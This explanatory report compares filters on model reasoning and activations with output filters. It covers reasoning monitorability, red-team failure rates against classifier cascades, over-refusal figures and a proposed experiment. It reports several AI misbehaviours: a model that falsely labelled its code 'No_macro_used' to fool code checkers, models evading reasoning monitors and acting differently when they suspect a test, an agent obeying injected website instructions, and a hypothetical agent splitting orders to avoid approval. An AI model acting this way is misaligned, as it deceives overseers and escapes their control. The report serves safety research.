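| Passing the task to a weaker model | A less capable answer | A risky subject in which the weaker model can do little harm |
| Pausing for a person's approval | Minutes or hours of waiting | An agent about to do something that it can't undo |
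| Full stop | The whole task | Strong evidence of serious harm |

Companies already use most of these for alarms about requests and outputs. OpenAI's help pages say that some requests about cybersecurity or biology need extra safety checks, which take longer, and that the user can retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company may send suspicious security requests to the older GPT-5.2, and that this can happen to legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the response depends on which classifier fires, and a cybersecurity alarm may switch the conversation to Opus 4.8.

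For agents that act on computer systems, OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed action with what the user has authorised. They should deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them, and block actions when no review is available. The last rule is sensible for deleting a database, but it could also delay a harmless configuration change overnight. Developers can limit such delays by letting the agent continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the paused action.

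Stopping an agent completely does the most damage in the middle of a long task. As Wintermute and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. Campbell and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which an agent defending a computer system reports that the job is done while the system remains exposed. A firewall that stops an agent should therefore show the operator which step it stopped, save the completed work and mark the task as unfinished.

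## Checking that the filtered reasoning decides what the model does

A firewall can record exactly which step it stopped, but that step may not have influenced what the model was about to do. Blocking a written thought prevents an act only if the act depends on that thought. If a man has already decided to buy a car and lists its advantages on the way to the dealer, interrupting the list won't stop him from buying it.

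Whether the thought causes the act matters less when the firewall halts the model, because halting stops the act either way. The thought only has to appear reliably before the act. Rewriting and redirecting also require the thought to be a cause, since the model goes on to answer and may otherwise reach the same answer without it.

### Removing a thought and watching the answer

To test for dependence, researchers can run a model many times from the same point in its reasoning, with the thought in place and with a neutral sentence instead:

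effect = share of harmful answers with the thought − share without it

In the retailer example, the thought might be "I'll take them at their word." The model may write it again after the replacement, so a good test also replaces it every time it returns. The table shows three possible results, using invented numbers of harmful answers per 100 runs.

| | Thought left in | Replaced once | Replaced whenever it returns |
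|---|---|---|---|
| The act depends on the thought | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| The act depends on it, but it comes back | 80 | 78 | 20 |
| The thought is only commentary | 80 | 79 | 78 |

A single redirection works in the first case. In the second, the firewall has to keep checking, and in the third, removing the thought is useless. The first case doesn't describe the jailbroken models that Ghosal and colleagues tested, because rejecting an unsafe step didn't help until the researchers also inserted a corrective phrase.

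OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, ran an experiment of this kind on thoughts about being tested. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from the reasoning and less common when they added them. The behaviour therefore depended at least partly on the written thoughts, and a firewall that deleted them as signs of scheming could make the model behave worse.

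### Refusals that thinking rarely changes

Most safety filters try to influence whether a model refuses, and written reasoning seems to affect that decision surprisingly little. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

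For each prompt, the researchers collected 32 answers with thinking on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same verdict, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where thinking changed the verdict, it mostly traded one kind of mistake for the other. Three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

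A majority verdict can stay the same even when a model's answers change a lot. If a model refuses a harmful request 30 times out of 32 without thinking and 18 times out of 32 with thinking, the verdict is refusal in both cases, although the number of harmful answers has risen from 2 to 14. Ri and colleagues also tried more lenient measures and still found no model that improved on both counts with thinking.

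They then looked at when the outcome becomes fixed. They sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one at several points, and had the model give eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

4 · *q* · (1 − *q*)

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. Coin flips would average 0.875. The models averaged less than 0.2 after only the first fifth of the reasoning, and even less at later cuts.

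If the model reaches the same verdict when its reasoning is cut off after the first fifth, either that fifth or the prompt alone could have determined the verdict. The comparison with thinking switched off suggests that the prompt determined it for most requests. A probe on the activations at the first token of reasoning also suggests this, because it predicted the final verdict with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The token itself was a much worse predictor.

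Traces still contain what looks like deliberation. Ri and colleagues had three other models mark each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. In 15% to 34% of traces, the lean reversed at least once. They sampled 100 answers from just before each reversal and 100 from just after it, and found no statistically significant difference for 71% to 92% of the reversals. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The few reversals that made a significant difference nearly always moved the answers in the direction they expressed.

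These results make it less certain that a firewall should target the self-jailbreaks that Mao and colleagues identified. When a model argues itself out of refusing, some of its argument may only rationalize a decision that the prompt had already determined. Retraining on corrected reasoning made the models safer, but it could have changed much more than their arguments. A more direct test would be to replace the excuse partway through a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and count the harmful answers.

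Text inserted from outside can still have a large effect. In REACT, changing a single early word accounted for nearly all the gain in safety. But Ri and colleagues found that inserted safety text mostly makes models refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. They tested three methods that insert such text while the model runs. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, the methods cut compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to between 30.7% and 38%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to between 43.5% and 49.1%. The effects on GPT-OSS-20B were much smaller and didn't all go in the same direction.

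The study covers only open models of moderate size and only the choice between refusing and complying. Other decisions may depend far more on the reasoning. When Merrill and Srivastava gave models a chance to deceive, the models often didn't settle on a choice until more than halfway through their reasoning, and a filter could still have changed the outcome before then.

### Unspoken thoughts

An act can also depend on a thought that the model never writes down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the source of the spider experiment, tests this dependence in several ways. Its title refers to a neuroscience theory that a small amount of information in the brain becomes available to many processes at once. The paper argues that the word-linked activation patterns, such as the one for "spider", play a similar role in Claude.

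On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, replacing the pattern for that step with the pattern for another concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The models were therefore often using the pattern, but a firewall that relied on a single swap would fail in at least three out of ten cases.

A thought can also be present without affecting the task. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was about equally visible in both tasks, so a detector would have fired in both, but replacing the pattern changed only the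 answer about the author.

Detectors can even pick up a part of the thought that has little effect on what the model does. In another test, the researchers averaged activations to represent an unspoken concept and split the result in two. The part made up of word-linked patterns accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the word-linked patterns fixed. A probe trained to recognise the concept could score very well by relying on the larger part, but editing along its direction might hardly change the model's behaviour. Developers who want to steer with a probe therefore have to test the edit separately.

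The researchers also suppressed unspoken thoughts by removing the ten most active word-linked patterns at each token across a band of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to write. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice exam questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero under the strongest version of the suppression. Its performance on school maths fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing a step down apparently shifted some of the model's reliance from its activations to the text, which a filter on written reasoning can screen.

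Some of the suppressed patterns, those for "fake" and "fictional", sometimes showed that Claude had recognised a safety test, and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that had been hidden. OpenAI and Apollo Research saw a similar effect when they edited written reasoning. In both cases, removing a thought gave researchers a better idea of what the model might do when it doesn't suspect a test, but a firewall that removed the same thoughts in ordinary use would remove a restraint on the model's behaviour.

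### Translating activations into sentences

Word-linked patterns show single words, which leave a lot to interpretation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces whole descriptions. One model turns an activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Leaving out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the first model learns to include it.

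Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons, and never suggested in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test. But The Decoder reports that the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed recognition of a test more than 5% of the time. In most evaluations, the model almost never mentioned this in its own words.

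A firewall reading Claude's text would have been right to let the refusal through. But the auditors need to know whether Claude would also have refused if it had believed Kyle was real. The description shows only that the suspicion was present, so they would have to suppress the suspicion and run the scene again to find out.

In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the omission was more worrying. The model's instructions prohibited macros and Python scripts, but it used Python anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true in its code. Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone who might check the code, but the descriptions of its activations included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The Decoder treats this as deliberate deception. The false label is good evidence for that reading and would be concerning even without the descriptions.

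The descriptions on their own are much weaker evidence. They get the general topic right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations and numbers only 24%, and they regularly include invented details. The method also takes a lot of compute and reads one layer at a time. For now it is better suited to audits, where people can check a suspicious description against other evidence, than to a firewall that has to decide within a second.

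### How well models control their own reasoning

A model might also choose what to leave out or disguise, which would make its written reasoning a poor basis for a filter. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tests whether models can do this on request. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing ordinary benchmark problems with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. They tested 13 models. No current frontier model complied in more than 15.4% of its traces, and the lowest score was 0.1%.

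The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures probably differ because OpenAI's covers only current frontier models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older. The models controlled their final output much better, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. When GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, it used it, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times.

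This is encouraging for a firewall, since a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning will have trouble disguising a plan it has to work out there. But the tests measured whether models follow instructions about style, and OpenAI says an ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals of their own accord. Leaving something out of the reasoning may also be easier than disguising it. A model can hardly solve a genetics problem without thinking about chromosomes, but it can label its code falsely without writing down why.

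Researchers have since become more pessimistic about monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing or will do. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues examined in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* how OpenAI's training choices affect how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it controls what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training also reasoned better without writing, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

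The reinforcement learning result seems to contradict the earlier study, in which one model's control over its reasoning fell more than tenfold during such training. But that model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on mathematics, and the effect may depend on the model and the task. Pachocki and colleagues also call both measurements imperfect proxies. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests.

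Other evidence supports OpenAI's forecast. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. He expects this kind of monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

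A model's growing ability to reason without writing is probably a greater threat to a cognitive firewall than its ability to disguise what it writes. A disguised plan still leaves something in the text that a better detector might recognise, but a text filter can't block a plan that the model works out without writing. Developers can partly counter this by choosing models that reason at length. OpenAI has found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that writes more can sometimes match a stronger one that writes less. But longer reasoning takes more computing power and makes users wait.

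### Stopping the reasoning or only reading it

Some researchers want to stop dangerous reasoning early, while others would let it continue and read it. The main argument for stopping it is that a monitor may respond too late. An agent can delete a database a second after deciding to, so a report an hour later can't prevent it. Early corrections can also be small, as SafeThink's were. And if users can see the reasoning, a dangerous method does harm as soon as the model writes it out.

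The argument for leaving reasoning unfiltered is that it remains informative. After a filter rewrites a step, the later steps partly respond to the filter's words, and nobody finds out what the model would have done otherwise. If a firewall had stopped Merrill and Srivastava's models at the first sign of deception, developers wouldn't have seen how often the reasoning returned to honesty, and they might have distrusted the models too much. Ri and colleagues also found that inserted safety text led to fewer reversals in models' reasoning. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the number of reversals per trace fell by as much as 95%, so the reasoning showed fewer of the doubts that might be useful to a monitor.

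Blocking could also make a forbidden plan harder for operators to recognise. If Soares is right that a capable model can reach such a plan through permitted thoughts, the firewall would remove only the most legible version of it.

Reading the model's reasoning is a safeguard only if something happens when the monitor finds a problem. Whether to stop the reasoning or delay the action that follows depends largely on where the harm occurs. If the text itself is dangerous, such as weapon instructions that the user can see as the model writes them, the firewall should stop it. If the harm requires a further action, an operator can let the model finish its reasoning and delay the action until a monitor has read the whole trace. For example, an agent could draft an email to a customer but have to wait a few seconds before sending it. This preserves the full trace as evidence, but the delays add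 up when an agent takes hundreds of actions.

A firewall that redirects the model should at least save the original step. Developers could later run a copy of the model from that step, without access to any real tools, and see what it would have done. If the copy usually does nothing harmful, the filter is blocking thoughts that don't usually lead to harm. If the redirected model still does the same harmful thing as the copy, the redirection isn't working.

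### Keeping the signal out of training

Blocking a thought while a model runs teaches the model nothing lasting, but penalising bad thoughts in training can remove the words without changing the behaviour. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak cites work by his OpenAI colleague Bowen Baker suggesting that a chain-of-thought monitor becomes less useful when developers use it to reward a model. OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models.

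Developers who use a firewall could easily break a commitment like this by accident. If they train the next model on the current model's traces and keep only those that passed the filter, they are selecting for reasoning that doesn't trigger it. To avoid this, they would need to store the filter's results separately and check that nothing in the training process uses them.

OpenAI has already had a similar accident, in which its training process graded some models' reasoning. The company investigated and concluded that this probably hadn't substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the incident. Such effects are hard to rule out completely because reasoning that has become less honest may look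 exactly like reasoning that has improved.

Developers may be able to shape a model's thoughts without penalising the ones it writes down. The global-workspace paper trained Claude on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, teaching it to express ethical principles at that point. Its behaviour on uninterrupted tasks improved too, though it wasn't trained on that, and patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its activations. Suppressing those patterns removed most of the improvement, so the better behaviour depended on the new thoughts.

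## Comparing cognitive firewalls with output filters

An output filter checks the text or action a model produces, so it works equally well whether or not the model's written reasoning led to that output. But it can't check anything until the output exists, and it has no information about why the model produced it.

| | Filter on written reasoning | Filter on activations | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
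| What it reads | The steps before the answer | The numbers behind each token | The reply or action |
| When it can act | After any step | Before the next token | As the reply appears, or before an action runs |
| Added cost | A second model reading what is often the longest text | Almost nothing per token, but each guarded model needs its own probe | A second model reading the reply |
| How to check an error | Read the raw reasoning and estimate what would have followed | Compare a score with labelled cases | Read the blocked reply |
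| Whom a wrongful stop harms | Anyone whose task involves thinking about harm | Anyone whose task produces similar activations | Anyone whose answer resembles a harmful one |

Cognitive firewalls act earlier than output filters, but the difference in timing is smaller than it looks. An exchange classifier can check a reply in batches of tokens while the model writes it, and an operator can hold an agent's action until a filter has approved it. Acting earlier matters most when users can see the reasoning, or when the model would otherwise spend an hour on a forbidden plan.

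The cost of filtering depends on how much text the filter processes. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second model of similar ability to check every interaction could double the cost of running the service. If a trace is ten times as long as the answer, a text filter that covers both processes 11 times as much text as an output filter.

A cognitive firewall's errors are harder to check than an output filter's. A reviewer can read a blocked reply and decide whether it was harmful, but a model halted mid-thought leaves no reply to read, and outsiders often can't read the thought either. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that nobody can reproduce a developer's monitoring results without the raw reasoning. Developers have reasons to withhold it, since rivals could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information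 that the answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw reasoning from several developers on agreed terms.

Text filters also tend to judge reasoning less accurately than answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filters on 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, reasoning and an answer. Fourteen did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on reasoning. The best filter's F1 score fell only from 86.1 on answers to 84.3 on reasoning, but the score for one version of Qwen3Guard fell from 83.6 to 75.7.

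Wu and colleagues also asked each filter to quote the words that justified its verdict. On reasoning traces, the best filter's quotations scored about 15 out of 100 for overlap with the reference passages. A reviewer therefore can't rely on the quoted words to explain why the filter stopped the model, although the low score doesn't show that the quotations were usually wrong. Three other models had chosen most of the reference passages, and a long trace may contain several equally good ones.

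### A plan made of ordinary actions

Suppose an AI purchasing agent needs $12,000 worth of parts, and any order above $5,000 requires a manager's approval. The agent reasons that three orders of $4,000 would avoid the wait, and places one a day over the next three days. An output filter that checks each order separately will pass all three. A filter that checks them together might detect the total, but that wouldn't show that the agent was avoiding approval, because firms also split orders for honest reasons, such as limited storage. The agent's reasoning does show this, so a cognitive firewall that checks the reasoning can stop the plan before the first order goes out.

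There is some evidence for this advantage. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors that read an agent's actions with monitors that also read its reasoning. Access to the reasoning helped when the agent openly described a side task that its actions didn't reveal. Even so, the paper's main monitor reads only actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the agent is doing. Korbak and colleagues mention agents that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A filter that checked only the amount and the payee might not have flagged the transfer.

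Davies and Bearman also cite the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its monitor for written reasoning would probably have caught this activity if it had been running, but this is the company's estimate of its own tool. A monitor without access to the reasoning might have caught it too, because a break-in leaves plenty of evidence in the agents' actions.

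### A harmful idea that the model rejects

The same purchasing agent might write in its reasoning, "Three smaller orders would avoid the approval. But the limit is there for a reason, so I'll ask the manager." An output filter receives only the request for approval and lets it through. A firewall that halts the agent after the first sentence prevents this honest request, and the firm doesn't get its parts.

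Merrill and Srivastava's honest traces suggest that such reversals may be common. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a model described ways to get a banned item past airport security, then refused to help in a reply that was safe to deliver.

Whether an output filter should pass an answer can depend on who can read the model's reasoning. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model, describes a test in which the model must keep a password secret unless the user already knows it. While checking a user's guess, the model sometimes wrote the real password in its reasoning and then answered correctly. The filter is right to pass that answer only if the reasoning is hidden from the user, because otherwise the model has already revealed the password.

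### Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four filtering systems for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest design uses one classifier for the request and another for the reply. The next replaces both with a single exchange classifier. The two-stage cascade runs all traffic through a small exchange classifier and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The production cascade starts with a probe instead of the small classifier.

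Paid testers tried to get past each system. In the table, a serious failure means that one method obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Guarded model | Relative compute | Serious failures | Failures per thousand test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
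| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The failure rate fell by about half when the filter began to read the request and reply together, before any system in the table used activations. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces compute. In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier used about 77% of the compute because it read everything, which left about 6.4 units for the larger one. The production cascade escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, so its second stage would use about 6.4 × 0.55 = 3.5 units, which equals the total reported for the whole cascade. By this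 rough calculation, replacing the small classifier with a probe cut the first stage's compute to almost nothing.

The production cascade refused more queries than either of the two systems before it. Anthropic says the cascade's refusal rate of 0.05% is an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the original system. The drop is only about a third from the rebuilt version of that system in the table. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, although the figure covers all queries.

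The failure rates are based on very few failures. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 failures on average in 198,000 queries, and if failures occurred independently, they would have had a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found about 1.8 on average, so the production cascade's single failure is no evidence that it is better than the exchange classifier.

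The test rounds differed too. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made testers more effective. The researchers also stopped charging queries against testers' credits, which may have encouraged more casual attempts and so lowered the failure rate per query. The guarded models also differed, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt this had much effect on the comparison of the first two systems, because earlier work suggests that the classifier matters more than the model behind it.

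Determined adversaries still defeat both kinds of filter. Anthropic acknowledges this about current defences in general, and OpenAI acknowledges it about monitors that read the reasoning of models like GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the probe and the text classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the detectors on the recorded attacks from their probe tests. The probe alone stopped nearly as many attacks as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores did much better than either alone. It also did better than an average of two text classifiers, which takes more computation to run.

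Averaging works when one detector is wrong and the other is right by a wide margin. Suppose that the errors in both scores have the same variance, σ², and that their correlation is ρ. The variance of the error in the average is then

σ² · (1 + ρ) / 2

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 5%, because the detectors nearly always make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3, it reduces the variance by 35%. (Both correlations are invented.)

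Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of the exchanges was less similar to the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings were to each other. Similar rankings don't necessarily mean shared errors, since two perfect detectors would also agree. But together with the better result from combining the probe and the text classifier, the finding suggests that each picks up something the other misses. The researchers had trained the probe on scores from another text classifier, so the difference probably comes from what the probe reads.

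The result is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, but equal weights worked almost as well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found a similar benefit on a different task, where adding a text model improved the probe's results even when the text model alone did worse than the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe also needs little enough computation to run on every token, using about 377,000 operations compared with 8 billion for a small text classifier. But only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents access to another developer's model usually has to rely on text.

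### A firewall around the dialogue

The system that Guida and colleagues published in July 2026 under the name Cognitive Firewall is an alternative for such companies. A separate model with 8 billion parameters reads the dialogue and answers four questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Intent:** what would a full answer give the user in practice?
- **Context:** is the user claiming a role or permission in order to unlock something?
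- **Consistency:** is the conversation moving towards a harmful goal?
- **Output:** does the proposed reply contain harmful content?

The system runs the first three gates before the protected model writes anything. Each gate returns one of two verdicts with a one-sentence reason, and a single danger verdict blocks the turn. The system has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants it to be stricter has to reword a gate's question.

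In the retailer example, the intent gate should block the user who wants to rob another shop, even if the model would have refused anyway, in which case the block would make no difference to the user. The defender's claim to look after forty servers should pass the context gate, which accepts ordinary mentions of a job. But a check that finds exposed servers might still fail the output gate.

Guida and colleagues protected a Mistral model and compared their system with several others, including Llama Guard 3 and IBM's Granite Guardian. The first four rows show the share of harmful attempts that succeeded, and the last shows the share of harmless requests refused.

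| Test set | No filter | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian | Cognitive Firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (100) | 45% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Gradual escalation (50) | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal spread over several turns (50) | 30% | 36% | 20% | 2% |
| Multi-turn attempts written by people (50) | 74% | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous (120) | 0% | 3% | 21% | 8% |

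The difference between Llama Guard's 36% and the 30% with no filter is three conversations and is probably due to chance, since the protected model can answer differently each time. A gap of a few points means little in sets this small. On the attempts written by people, even the difference between 14% and Granite Guardian's 26% isn't statistically significant.

In this system, checking the dialogue and checking the reply caught partly different cases. On attempts written by people, the three early gates alone blocked 68% before any harm, the output gate alone blocked 66%, and all four together blocked 86%. The output gate also caused most of the wrongful refusals. Removing it cut over-refusal from 8% to 2%, but raised the success rate of those attempts from 14% to 32%.

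Guida and colleagues argue against averaging the four gates' scores because three reassuring scores could mask a strong warning from the fourth. Cunningham and colleagues improved their system by averaging the scores from the probe and the text classifier. Both can be right, because the probe and the classifier estimate the same thing, while the four gates measure different things and a bad score on any one of them is enough to justify a block.

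Guida and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They developed the gates' instructions on some of the test conversations. Results were similar on conversations they had held back, with 2% over-refusal, but they leave a full test on new data to future work. The model that judged harm came from the same family as the one that ran the gates. They measured over-refusal only on single messages, so nobody knows how often the consistency gate would interrupt a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject. They also didn't measure how much delay the three or four checks add to each turn.

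### An experiment that would isolate the effect of blocking thoughts

Neither system cleanly compares blocking thoughts with blocking outputs. Cunningham and colleagues' probe looks for harmful content, as the text classifier does, and Guida and colleagues' gates read only the dialogue. A clean comparison would use the same model and tasks, and vary what the filter reads separately from what it stops.

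| Condition | What the detector reads | What happens after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Nothing | Nothing |
| Output filter | The reply or action | The system withholds it |
| Reasoning monitor | The reasoning | The model finishes thinking, then the system withholds the reply or action |
| Cognitive firewall | The reasoning | The system stops or redirects the reasoning at once |
| Random interruption | Nothing | The system interrupts at random points, as often as the firewall does |

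Comparing the output filter with the reasoning monitor shows what reading the reasoning adds, and comparing the monitor with the firewall shows what blocking it adds. If random interruptions reduce harm almost as much as the firewall does, the firewall's choice of thoughts to block accounts for little of the reduction.

The detectors should use the same underlying model and similar amounts of training data. Researchers should set the detectors' thresholds so that each condition stops the same share of harmless tasks, then compare how much harm gets through, how many harmless tasks succeed and how long they take. The tasks should include both plans made of ordinary actions and cases where the model rejects a harmful idea. Each condition would need about 1,500 dangerous tasks to distinguish a 5% rate of harmful outcomes from a 3% rate with reasonable confidence.

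Each trace also needs two labels, one for whether a thought fits the forbidden definition and one for whether the outcome was harmful. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) makes this distinction by instructing a judge model to predict whether the final answer will be harmful, not to rate the reasoning. Wu and colleagues' data already labels reasoning and answers separately, so it would be useful for building the detectors. But two of the four models that produced it had been edited to suppress refusals, and the data consists of replies to prompts rather than long tasks. Recorded traces also can't show what a model does after an interruption, so the experiment would need live runs.

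Developers already make part of this comparison. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report how well monitors perform when they see only actions, only reasoning, or both, and Anthropic publishes a comparison with and without reasoning on one test of hidden sabotage. These comparisons measure the value of reading the reasoning but not the value of blocking it. Davies and Bearman add that if the benefit of reading the reasoning shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or monitors that see only actions have improved. OpenAI has reported a substantial fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so a result from an older model might not hold for a newer one.
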